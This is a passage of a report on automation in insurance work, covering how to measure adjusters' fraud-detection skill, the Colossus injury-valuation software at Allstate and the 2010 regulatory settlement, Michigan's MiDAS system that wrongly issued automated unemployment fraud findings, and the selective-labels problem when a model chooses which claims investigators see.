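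Doctors learn sooner than insurance adjusters whether their judgments were right. A laboratory can identify a suspected adenoma after a doctor removes it, and a missed adenoma may later develop into cancer in an identifiable patient. Adjusters seldom get either kind of correction.

The adenoma detection rate is a useful measure of doctors' skill even though nobody knows how many adenomas they missed. If the mix of patients stays roughly the same, a falling rate suggests that doctors are missing more. An insurer could similarly track how often its adjusters prove fraud in the claims they investigate without AI. However, fraudsters may change their behaviour when an insurer adopts new software, so a change in this rate might not reflect a change in the adjusters' skill.

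Fraud is also much rarer than adenomas, which makes a decline harder to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from a rate *p*₁ to a rate *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about this many cases in each period:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% requires about 820 colonoscopies before and 820 after, slightly more than the Polish clinics had. Fraud is rarer, so an insurer would need more cases. If its adjusters proved fraud in 0.5% of claims, the upper limit that Discovery Life gives for its own, and the rate fell by the same proportion, to just under 0.4%, it would need about 63,000 claims in each period. A company with 9,000 claims a month would need seven months to collect the first 63,000 before it installed the software. If it then set aside 5% of its claims for adjusters to handle unaided,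 it would need almost twelve years to collect the second 63,000.

Insurers can avoid this problem by testing adjusters on closed files, where they can include as many proven frauds as they like. If adjusters used to recognise 80% of the frauds in such a test and now recognise 63%, about 110 readings of fraudulent files in each period would be enough to detect the decline. The test would measure skill better than attention, because an adjuster who knows she is being tested will look harder than she does in ordinary work, when almost every claim is honest. To measure both, the insurer could add disguised copies of closed files to the normal queue, where a wrong decision on them would not affect any customer.

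## Colossus: software that values injury claims, and the adjusters who use it

In the 1990s American insurers began using a program called Colossus to estimate what injury claims were worth, a judgement that adjusters had previously made from experience. Colossus is not used to detect fraud or decide whom to insure, so it is only indirectly related to the main subject of this report. But it changed the adjusters' job, and regulators later examined in detail how one large insurer used it.

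### Insurance offices in the 1980s

Insurers were early users of office computers, and sociologists studied these companies to test Harry Braverman's argument in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman argued that managers break skilled work into simple steps, keep the planning for themselves and leave employees with tasks that need little knowledge. He thought most jobs required less and less skill even as workers became better educated.

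Shoshana Zuboff observed eight workplaces for *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). One was an office that handled dental insurance claims, according to Management Today's *I wouldn't bank on IT* (1988). Zuboff reported that managers there reduced what clerks had to know because they wanted claims processed faster. One manager told her that the work now required less thought and judgement because the machine took care of much of the quality.

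Other people in her study gained from computers. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, many white-collar employees found their work more mechanical and felt chained to their desks, but others found it more interesting and came to understand their company better. Zuboff explained the difference by separating two things a computer can do. As Burton-Jones summarises it in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, a computer can "automate" a task by performing it and "informate" by recording data about the work that people can learn from. A dental claims system automates when it pays a bill, and informates if a clerk can use its records to notice that one dentist fits three times as many crowns as nearby dentists.

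Zuboff thought that using such records takes a new kind of skill, including abstract thinking and explicit reasoning, and that employees develop it only if managers let them act on what they find. She also described a vicious circle in which managers limit their staff's discretion and the staff, feeling they have none, withdraw from the work. The loop at AccComp is similar, except that the accountants there gave up their judgement for convenience.

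In *Computer Rationalization and the Transformation of Work*, Eileen Appelbaum and Peter Albin reached a similar view from four case studies of insurers. Some companies used computers to divide work into small, closely controlled steps, while others used them to combine tasks and let employees make more decisions. If insurers with similar technology could organize work in either way, the technology alone did not determine how much skill a job required.

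### How Colossus values an injury

An injured person can claim special damages for medical bills, lost wages and other financial losses, and general damages for pain, lost enjoyment of life and other non-financial harm. Adjusters used to value general damages largely from their experience of similar claims, whereas Colossus values them by rule.

*Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012), written for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, traces Colossus to an Australian government insurer that was losing money in 1988 and wanted to reduce its claims payments. Mark Romano, the main author, had been the leading specialist on Colossus at Allstate, one of the largest American motor insurers. According to *Hazards of Relying on Computer Technology in Claim Settlements* (Ryles, 2007), the program's later owner, Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), claimed that more than 19,000 American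 adjusters used it.

The fullest public description of Allstate's version is in the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010). An adjuster reads the medical records and enters the injuries, treatment and prognosis. The program uses about 600 injury profiles and about 10,000 rules to assign severity points, from zero to hundreds of thousands for the gravest injuries. The insurer sets the curve that converts these points into dollars, and can set a different one for each region. Allstate had 119 regions.

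The adjuster also enters the special damages, the claimant's share of the blame for the accident, and any offsets, which are amounts to deduct. The program combines them:

recommended value = (general damages + special damages) × (1 − claimant's share of blame) − offsets

Suppose the curve puts a driver's whiplash at $6,000, her bills and lost wages come to $4,000, and the adjuster thinks she was 10% to blame. The recommended value is then $9,000. Romano and Hunter say the program shows this figure as the top of a range, with the bottom usually 20% lower, so the adjuster would see $7,200 to $9,000.

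If the insurer then lowers its curve by 20%, her general damages fall to $4,800 and the top of the range to $7,920, even though her injury and the facts the adjuster entered are the same.

### Who decides what a point is worth

Insurers call setting the curve "tuning", and it begins with adjusters' expertise. Romano and Hunter explain that when an insurer buys Colossus, CSC asks a group of experienced adjusters to agree on values for hypothetical injuries. The insurer also runs a sample of settled claims through the program and compares the recommended amounts with what it paid. The insurer can then keep the curve close to past payments or set it lower.

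From then on, the insurer updates the curve from recent settlements. Allstate did so about every 12 to 18 months, using a figure called the payment rate:

payment rate = total paid on a group of claims ÷ total that Colossus recommended for them

A rate of 1.00 means that the company pays, on average, what the program recommends. Under rules it adopted in 2010, Allstate generally adjusts a region's curve if the rate falls below 0.98 or rises above 1.02.

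This check is weak because the program influences the payments used to test it. Suppose adjusters have been settling a certain injury for $10,000, and the insurer tunes Colossus to recommend $8,000. If the adjusters keep paying $10,000, the payment rate is 1.25 and the company can see that the curve is too low. If they pay $8,000 because the program recommends it, the rate is 1.00 and the curve looks right. The check therefore works only if someone moves settlements away from the recommendation, such as a claimant's lawyer who refuses the offer or an adjuster who thinks the injury is worth more. An adjuster who cannot value an injury without the program does not correct it in this way.

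As a partial safeguard, the 2010 rules require a senior manager to order a review of how a region's staff evaluate claims if Allstate leaves that region's curve unchanged for two tuning periods in a row.

The choice of claims to include also matters. Allstate's rules exclude claims paid at the policy limit, among others. Staff also review claims settled at least 50% above or below the program's figure, and may remove one only if factors that Colossus does not consider had a large effect on the payment. Specialists in the field judge whether an adjuster paid more because of an unusual fact or because the program undervalued the injury, and the head office rechecks at least a tenth of the removals. Adjusters, who once decided what a whiplash injury was worth, now supply data that other people can exclude.

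### What adjusters still decided

Colossus left adjusters with a good deal of judgement. They assessed whether witnesses were credible, who was to blame and whether the accident had caused the injury. They also translated medical files into codes, and their choice of codes could change the result considerably. Romano and Hunter give the example of a scan showing a herniated disc. If the adjuster finds no statement that the disc is pressing on the spine, she might enter a soft-tissue injury instead, and the program then recommends a much lower settlement. Romano and Hunter object that insurers trained adjusters without medical qualifications to second-guess doctors in this way. An adjuster needs some medical knowledge to do this, whether or not it was fair to claimants.

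Some adjusters also learned to control the program. Insurance Services Office (ISO), which sold a competing product, wrote a paper for potential customers that Romano and Hunter quote. ISO accepted that Colossus cut payments by about 20% in trials, but said most insurers' savings later shrank to between 1% and 7% because adjusters had learned which answers produced the figure they wanted. It said many boasted of knowing how to "outsmart Colossus".

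ISO had an interest in making its rival look unreliable. But if ISO was right, these adjusters still had their own idea of what a claim should settle for, since they needed a figure in mind to steer the program towards it. That figure may just have been what the claimant's lawyer would accept, rather than a careful valuation.

ISO offered insurers a way to stop adjusters from repeatedly reassessing the same claim. Its product recorded every assessment an adjuster ran and could alert a supervisor if she ran eight or ten on one claim, because she probably needed more training. An insurer that wanted human oversight would have asked her why she disagreed with the first result.

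How much freedom adjusters had depended on their employer. Another insurer's notes from the 1990s, which became public in a lawsuit, describe the rules at several companies. Ohio Casualty required adjusters to stay within the program's range on many claims unless a manager waived the requirement. Motorist Mutual let them go above the range with a supervisor's approval, and St. Paul left the decision to the adjuster. This supports Appelbaum and Albin's point about choice, because the same program deskilled the job much more at one company than at another.

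The regulators who examined Allstate said it had no rule that adjusters must follow the program. An internal memo to managers, which Romano and Hunter reproduce, suggests that it had little need for one. According to the memo, adjusters could pay more than the top of the program's range if the amount was within their authority, but most preferred to stay within the range or below it.

### The claim about less experienced staff

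Romano and Hunter write that insurers have been able to hire less experienced employees for injury claims because the programs now make many of the decisions. If that is true, Colossus reduced the skill the job requires.

Romano had 28 years of experience in claims and had trained Allstate's staff on the system, so he was well placed to know. But he was also campaigning against the way insurers used it, and the report has no figures on adjusters' experience, pay or training before and after Colossus. An insurer might also have given small whiplash claims to recruits and kept its veterans for serious injuries. That would lower the average experience of the people using the program even if no veteran's job had changed.

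The report also does not show skill decay, because nobody compared what adjusters could do unaided before and after they used the program. A case that Ryles describes does show an adjuster acting on a computer's figure without understanding it, though the program was not Colossus and valued cars rather than injuries. In *Meier v. Aetna*, an Illinois case from 1986, the owner of a 1962 car had insured it for $5,000. After a crash destroyed the car, the adjuster entered its details into a valuation program and offered the owner the $2,000 it produced. The adjuster admitted at trial that he had no idea how the program had arrived at that figure.

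### The Allstate settlement

By 2009, claimants, lawyers and consumer groups had spent years accusing Allstate of using Colossus to underpay people. Insurance regulators from Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York then led an 18-month examination of the company. In 2010 Allstate agreed to pay $10 million, most of it to train regulators' staff to examine claims software. Claims Journal (2010) reported that 45 states would share the money, while the Consumer Federation of America says 47 states were part of the agreement.

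The money went to training because regulators had lacked the expertise. Steve Nachman, a New York regulator, told PropertyCasualty360 (2010) that the program had been a "black box" to them. People outside an insurer cannot be relied on to notice if its own managers do not understand its software either.

The examiners considered over a million pages of documents and data on nearly two million injury claims, and they interviewed more than 40 current and former claims employees. They identified no institutional underpayment, but they concluded that managers needed to supervise the tuning more closely, with firm criteria for choosing claims and a uniform method for deciding how many to use in each region. The agreement records no evidence of impropriety in any particular choice of claims. Nachman was more critical in an interview for CLM, an association of claims professionals. He said regional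 managers had too much discretion over tuning, and that some had entered unnecessary data and left out important data such as jury verdicts.

These findings do not establish that Allstate paid claimants the right amounts, because the examiners decided not to review individual claim files. Romano and Hunter quote an undated company memo that describes the program as tuned to about 20% below what Allstate's regions had been paying on average. They also complain that the examiners never interviewed Romano. A separate Consumer Federation of America leaflet, *Some Auto Insurers May Be Underpaying Bodily Injury Claims*, suggests that Allstate may have corrected its practices before the examination began.

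Under the agreement, in which it admitted no fault, Allstate had to:

- tell claimants that it might use Colossus on their claims;
- follow written rules for tuning and have its internal auditors check them;
- put its main practices for injury claims into one manual that all adjusters could consult;
- refrain from requiring adjusters to settle solely on the program's figure, or rewarding them for settling above or below it.

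Regulators were to check compliance every year until the end of 2015. Romano and Hunter point out that the ban on rewards covered adjusters and the colleagues who helped them set values, but not their managers, many of whom could earn bonuses. A manager whose bonus depends on low payments can pressure an adjuster without offering her a reward.

Nachman said regulators wanted Colossus to be a guide and not a controlling factor. To use it that way, adjusters need permission to disagree with the program and enough skill to know when they should. The agreement protects their right to disagree. It also provides for retraining in the new procedures and for audits of whether staff entered data correctly, but it does not require Allstate to check whether adjusters can value an injury without the program.

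### Consistency and savings

The industry defends Colossus mainly by arguing that two adjusters can offer very different sums for the pain of the same broken wrist. Ed Charlton of CSC told CLM that the program can make evaluations more consistent and less subjective. Nachman agreed that insurers have every right to seek consistency. In their agreement, the regulators accept that claims software can benefit the public by making settlements more objective and efficient.

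If experienced adjusters disagreed widely about similar injuries, some of what they called expertise was habit or temperament. That is a serious argument against preserving their judgement for its own sake. But a program can also be consistently wrong. If an insurer sets the program's valuations 20% too low, it underpays every claimant, whereas the errors of generous and strict adjusters partly cancel out in the company's accounts.

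Documents from the lawsuit suggest that savings mattered at least as much as consistency when CSC sold the program. One sales presentation put the average saving at 19.8%. A guide for CSC's consultants later advised them to use vaguer words such as "consistency" instead of "savings". Lower payments do not prove underpayment, because pain has no market price against which to check a settlement. Allstate had redesigned its claims process because its injury payments were rising faster than inflation, medical prices and the industry's average, and some of its earlier settlements may have been too high.

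### How far Braverman's thesis fits

Staff at Allstate's head office decided what each severity point was worth, while adjusters entered the facts and negotiated within limits. This division of work fits Braverman's prediction that planning would move upwards.

Braverman thought employers simplified work mainly to control it and pay less for it, but that motive fits Colossus less well. Insurers that bought the program were chiefly trying to pay less for injuries, and saving on adjusters' pay would have been an added benefit. The company that owned Colossus in 1993 predicted that it would save Allstate about $308 million in claims payments.

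Braverman's critics also have a point about who lost skill. Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, challenged the theory and evidence behind Braverman's thesis, and used the computerisation of clerical work to expose weaknesses in its methods. *De-Skilling and Technological Change* questions whether office work lost much skill at all. In the usual account, clerks went from being management trainees in small counting houses to being minor employees of large bureaucracies. Comparing the two groups can mislead, because the later clerks might never have got a job in a counting house.

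Allstate's reorganisation in the 1990s also created skilled jobs. Experienced employees called evaluation consultants reviewed each injury file after the adjuster had finished, and set her negotiating range. Over 90% of the claims on which Allstate used Colossus settled within the consultant's range. Because an experienced person had set that range, the figure does not show that adjusters obeyed the software. Romano's job, which required a detailed understanding of both injuries and the program, did not exist before Colossus.

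The adjuster's job therefore no longer required one important kind of judgement, while a few specialists took on more of it. This can work well as long as the company can replace the specialists. But if adjusters no longer learn to value injuries themselves, fewer will be ready to become evaluation consultants. Insurers that automate routine underwriting may have the same difficulty with their trainees.

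Colossus also still needed such people. For permanent impairments, Allstate's 2010 rules call for meetings at least every five years in which experienced employees agree on the value of sample injuries, and CSC turns their answers into a new curve. By the first of these meetings, planned for 2012, Allstate's adjusters had been using the program for about 16 years, and they may have learned some of the values they gave from it. Allstate could have checked by asking each of them to write down a figure and their reasons before the discussion began.

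## MiDAS: unemployment fraud decided by software in Michigan

At Allstate, an adjuster still had to act on the program's figure before the company paid anyone. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's software could open a fraud case, decide it and start collecting the money without an employee looking at the file. The agency is a public insurer that taxes employers and pays benefits to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own while they look for work. When the agency later reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, it reversed about 70% of them.

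The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money when it planned the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The state's Auditor General had also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the agency wanted software to decide as many parts of the claims process as possible.

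### From a mismatched record to a seized tax refund

Five claimants sued over the system. In December 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in an *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*. MiDAS followed "logic trees", chains of fixed rules that the agency wrote and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, turned into code.

When a claimant's record did not match what an employer had reported, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If they did not answer, the rules treated them as having deliberately lied or hidden something. Claimants who answered could get the same result by ticking certain multiple-choice options, even if they also said they had not meant to give false information. Fraud required intent, which MiDAS had no means of assessing.

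The agency also inferred fraud from wages. It often had only an employer's total for a three-month quarter, so it spread that total evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose a cook earns $3,900 in January, loses his job and claims benefits in February and March. His pay averages $300 a week over the quarter, so he appears to have hidden earnings in weeks when he truthfully reported none. The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended averaging when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible account of his earnings.

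MiDAS usually made its findings at night and then generated the letters. Two of them had the same title and form number but different contents, and neither gave the agency's reasons for thinking the claimant had acted deliberately. A third demanded repayment plus a penalty of two or four times the overpayment, depending on whether the overpayment reached $500. Patti Cahoo, one of the five claimants, was told to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, the system demanded payment and intercepted tax refunds, and the agency could then garnish wages.

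The judge was summarising evidence before any trial, so a jury might have disagreed about some details. But the agency has acknowledged the automated findings and the averaging of wages.

### Three error rates

News reports and legal articles give different figures for how often MiDAS was wrong, mainly because the agency reviewed the cases in stages.

| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Reversed |
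|---|---|---|
| Fully automated, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Fully automated, final count (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement, final count (August 2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

The first figure comes from a review the agency did with the US Department of Labor. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of the 22,427 cases turned out not to be fraud. The agency published the other two figures in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

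The 93% and 85% reversal rates both describe fully automated findings, but the first review covered only some of them. If all the cases in the first review are also in the final count, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining 17,768, a lower rate than in the first review. The agency also seems to have changed how it sorted the cases. In May 2017 it put about 28,000 of roughly 50,000 cases in the group with human involvement. By August that group had shrunk to 22,589 while the total had grown to 62,784, and the agency gave no reason for the change.

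Later writers have overstated these numbers. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies the 93% to more than 60,000 findings, although the final rate for all of them was about 70%. Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, writes that more than 34,000 people were wrongly accused, but that figure is 85% of 40,195 cases, and some people had more than one case.

In most of the reversed cases, the agency says, people had not intended fraud but had still received benefits they were not entitled to. The agency also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so a few people who had hidden earnings may have been cleared. The final count leaves out another 4,955 cases resolved on appeal.

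### Cases that a person had handled

The last two rows of the table cover different cases, so they don't show that human review halved the error rate. MiDAS closed the first group using whatever information it had, while the second went to an investigator for further review or action. If the referred cases had stronger evidence, fewer of the findings would have been wrong even if the investigators had changed nothing.

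The review also covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, which left out any that investigators had dropped as false alarms. We therefore can't work out from the published rate how many errors investigators caught. Suppose they received 1,000 flagged cases in which 440 people were innocent, and cleared none of them. Then 44% of the fraud findings would be wrong. If 700 were innocent and investigators cleared 464 of them, the figure would still be 44%.

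Employees let many false fraud findings through. Close to 10,000 people, or slightly fewer if some had several cases, were falsely found to have committed fraud after an employee had been involved. One reason is that staff who decided cases used the same logic trees as the software, so when a rule was bad, applying it correctly gave them the same wrong answer.

The agency's interim figures suggest that much of the problem came from the rules. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), it reported on 14,454 cases with staff involvement, of which it had reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged wages. Excluding those cases, about 20% of the remaining findings were still wrong. Ordinary checking could have caught some of these errors. In 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant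 and learned something new, and in 5% there had been no overpayment, so there could have been no fraud.

"Human involvement" could also mean very little. In Cahoo's case, an examiner opened a fraud file in May 2014, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. A year later, the agency found her guilty of fraud because she had not answered it. In the case of another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, an agency witness said that an examiner had made the findings, but the computer record showed automatic changes a few seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

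Michigan's staff could not provide much oversight by working through the logic trees again. An insurer that reports how many of its decisions a person has reviewed should therefore also report what that person was free to change.

### Missing records, missing replies and penalty income

Even a sensible rule would have produced errors with the data that MiDAS had. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press article republished by Government Technology, describes appeal decisions and internal records that the newspaper obtained. These documents suggest that the agency had trouble moving records from its 30-year-old mainframe. MiDAS also could not read documents that claimants had faxed or posted and staff had scanned into a separate system.

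Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, truthfully told the agency that he had quit his job, and it refused him benefits. MiDAS then accused him of fraud. At his hearing in April 2014, the agency's representative admitted that Kester had not committed fraud, and the judge blamed a "glitch" in the new system. The agency would not confirm that it had a general problem with importing data, and nobody has published a count of the fraud findings caused by such a problem.

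Poor notice kept many claimants from correcting such mistakes. The questionnaire did not warn them that the agency would treat silence as fraud, although CSG had recommended making clear that a reply was not voluntary. Some cases went back to 2007, and by the time the agency wrote, people had moved or had found work and stopped checking their accounts. A missing reply led to a finding of fraud, and the agency never heard why the finding was wrong. The state's Auditor General later told the agency to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

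Private insurers have a small advantage here, because a customer waiting for a claim payment has a reason to open the letter. These insurers also usually treat a high fraud score as grounds to investigate.

The agency gained financially from findings of fraud. According to Michigan Public's *State review*, its fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. This may have made officials slower to ask questions, though it doesn't prove that they knowingly tolerated false findings to raise money. Charette says the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold soon after the launch. Auditors had criticised the agency for missing fraud, so it could easily see the increase as success, but someone who had spent years deciding these cases might have questioned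 why there were suddenly so many more suspects.

### The examiners

It is hard to establish how many such people had left. Charette says that the agency planned to cut more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. Kohl writes that the state laid off many employees, but gives no number and cites a newspaper opinion piece. No official or court document appears to confirm Charette's figure or show how many of those who left were experienced fraud examiners. There is better evidence for when the automated fraud findings ended. The agency and the court both give August 2015, though Charette gives September.

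The court record also shows that the agency took examiners out of many decisions. CSG had advised it to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought the penalties too harsh. Those examiners may have been too lenient, but they may also have learned from experience that most overpayments are honest mistakes. The later review found honest mistakes in most of the cases it reversed. CSG suggested keeping examiners to review the decisions MiDAS recommended, and requiring a manager's approval when an examiner disagreed. Even that arrangement would have made it easier for examiners to agree with the software than to disagree.

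The employees who dealt with the consequences of fraud findings would have had difficulty noticing errors. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's later *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* describes their work. When someone accused of fraud went bankrupt, staff assembled a file for the state's lawyers but had no procedure for checking whether the finding was valid. Claimants who called the collections unit to dispute a finding were told to hang up and call customer service.

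Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded". He was a defendant in the case, so he had a reason to distance himself from the rules, and he later drafted a letter to the Department of Labor defending automated decisions. A colleague testified that the two of them had looked into whether the agency was treating all overpayments as fraud and concluded that it wasn't. Eventually, staff told the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had the automatic decisions switched off.

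Nobody tested Michigan's examiners before or after MiDAS to measure skill decay, and the automated findings lasted less than two years. Automation complacency also explains the automated cases poorly, because MiDAS made errors from the start and often nobody was assigned to check it. The case shows errors going uncorrected when the people who could notice them no longer take part in the decision. Some of those people still worked at the agency, but that helped little while managers did not act on what they said.

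### Repairing the damage

In August 2015 the agency went back to having trained staff investigate and decide every fraud case, though it still used MiDAS to identify suspicious ones. In September the Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system may not make a finding of fraud. The agency replied that it could find no such limit in the regulations, but the department formally ruled against it in November. Michigan later changed its law to prohibit fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer, and cut the maximum penalty from 400% of the overpayment to 100%.

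The agency first reviewed the old cases that MiDAS had decided alone. In January 2017, the month it reassigned Moffett-Massey, it extended the review to the others (Associated Press, 2017). The full review ended in August 2017 and led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. To settle a federal lawsuit, the agency agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, obtain wage records it could match to particular weeks, and delay collection while an appeal was pending (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017).

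The agency also had to bring in outside expertise. It hired the former head of Utah's unemployment insurance programme and called on national specialists to examine how it checked identities and collected debts. When the Free Press asked whether data had been lost in the move to MiDAS, a spokesman said that most of the leadership had changed since then and that the new managers were trying to find out. He never gave an answer. He may have been evading the question because the state was facing lawsuits, but his response is also consistent with the agency no longer employing the people who knew.

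Compensation took longer, although claimants had sued the state in 2015, in *Bauserman*. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports that the same court ruled four to three in July 2022 that the claimants could seek damages. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge approved the settlement in January 2024. It covered about 3,000 people, a small fraction of the people whose fraud findings the agency had reversed. In the separate federal case, Ferguson's *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (2023) reports that an appeal court sharply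 criticised the system but decided that the agency's leaders need not face a jury. Kohl says that the agency has continued to collect from some people who missed the 30-day deadline for an appeal.

Software errors still went undetected after people took over the decisions. State auditors later examined a 20-month period and found that the agency had set penalties too low about half the time, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. They said that the agency had programmed its fraud software incorrectly and might have failed to impose another $840 million in penalties. This time the errors favoured the people being penalised, so they had no reason to complain.

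In 2022 the agency chose Deloitte to build a replacement for MiDAS, at a cost of more than $78 million over ten years. Iosco News' *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* gave 2025 as the expected completion date. The new system, MiUI, took over employers' taxes in February 2026 and fully launched on 9 November 2026. The old online accounts, which ran on MiDAS, are now permanently offline, according to Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026).

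Briscoe (2026) reports in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* that state officials want MiUI to automate standard procedures so that staff can give more attention to complex claims. Those staff will then see fewer ordinary claims, which make odd ones easier to recognize. It is too early to know how accurate the system is. At the launch, the agency warned that some people might receive notices saying they had confirmed their eligibility late, partly because the old system had been shut down for a week. It promised to review each case individually and expected to find that most of these people were not late or had a good excuse.

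## Fraud investigation when a model chooses the cases

At private insurers, a model usually scores the claims, and people investigate those with high scores and decide what happened. Software seldom finds a customer guilty of fraud on its own, the way MiDAS did in Michigan. But because the model chooses which claims investigators see, it also determines what experience they gain.

### How scoring changes an investigator's caseload

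A hypothetical insurer receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. At first its staff read claims as they come in, so 2% of what they see is fraud. Then the insurer buys a model that flags 3,000 claims, and its investigators work only on those.

| Claims | Number | Fraudulent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% |
| Flagged | 3,000 | 1,200 | 40% |
| Not flagged | 97,000 | 800 | 0.8% |

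The model saves a lot of work, since staff picking claims at random would have to read 60,000 to find 1,200 frauds. But the investigators lose contact with ordinary claims, and they never see the 800 frauds the model missed.

The change is less abrupt in a real special investigation unit, because adjusters picked out suspicious claims long before insurers had models. But dozens of adjusters with different hunches probably sent investigators a more varied set of cases than a model does. Mouna Eksteen, who runs the company behind the Veritas platform in South Africa, told ITWeb, "Our investigators go where the risk is, not through every claim."

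Investigators who see only flagged claims can also misjudge how strongly a red flag indicates fraud. Suppose that 30% of fraudsters and 5% of honest customers claim within a month of buying a policy. Among all 100,000 claims, 600 fraudulent ones and 4,900 honest ones come that early, so an early claim is fraudulent about 11% of the time. If the same percentages hold among flagged claims, 360 fraudulent ones and 90 honest ones come early, so an early claim there is fraudulent 80% of the time. An investigator who learned only from flagged claims would be far too suspicious of early claims elsewhere.

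An experiment on airport baggage screening suggests that knowing ordinary cases is valuable in itself. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021) divided 60 novices into three groups. One learned to recognise threats in X-ray images, another learned only safe items, and the third learned some of each. All three groups then judged whether bags were dangerous. On bags with few or no repeated items, the safe-items group scored 1.34 on a scale where zero means guessing, and the threats-only group scored 0.81. The mixed group also outperformed the threats-only group.

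Threats vary more than safe items, which may be why knowing the safe ones helped. The same may be true of fraud, although honest claims vary far more than laptops do. The training lasted under an hour, and half of the test bags contained a threat, so the result is weak evidence about experienced staff. Still, it is a reason not to train a recruit entirely on proven frauds.

### Frauds that never become training data

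After a year, the hypothetical insurer wants to retrain its model. It has investigated only 3,000 claims, so it can either leave the other 97,000 out of the training data or label them honest because nobody has shown otherwise. If it labels them honest, the training data will include 800 frauds marked as honest claims.

Suppose 300 of those frauds came from a clinic that bills for treatment it never gave. The new model will probably score the clinic's claims even lower, so investigators still won't see any, and the clinic can safely send more. The fraud team reports that 40% of its investigations find fraud, the same share as last year. Its manager cannot tell from this figure that the model catches only 60% of all fraud, because nobody at the insurer knows there were 2,000 frauds.

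Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) defines it as a setting where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes, so the known cases are not a random sample. The paper credits Lakkaraju and others with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017, and notes that medical researchers had long studied a version called verification bias. In a standard example, a court finds out whether a defendant would return for his hearing only if the judge releases him on bail. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) lists insurance among the fields with this problem, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists financial auditing.

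*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes fraud detection systems whose operators never verify the cases they flag but eventually learn the truth about the rest. For example, a bank that blocks a card payment may never find out whether it was genuine, but a cardholder will report a fraudulent payment that went through. Insurers face a harder problem because nobody reports a false claim that the insurer has paid.

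Reweighting the data may not solve the problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail here. For example, the insurer cannot give more weight to investigated claims from the clinic if it has none. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling some gaps with the judgements on which experts consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this idea in simulations based on a child-protection hotline, where the agency learns what happened only in the cases it follows up. The method did better than the alternatives except in its known failure mode.

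An insurer could use this method only if its experts still judged claims independently. If ten adjusters call a claim honest because they have all seen the same low score, their agreement adds no information beyond that score.

### Looking for something rare

Adjusters who pay the unflagged claims are the last people who could notice the 800 frauds the model missed. Research on visual search suggests that they will overlook many of them because fraud is rare among those claims.

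Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools in images made of overlapping photographs. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that training doesn't remove the problem.

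It also affects experts in their ordinary work. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where half the scans showed cancer, and they missed 12%.

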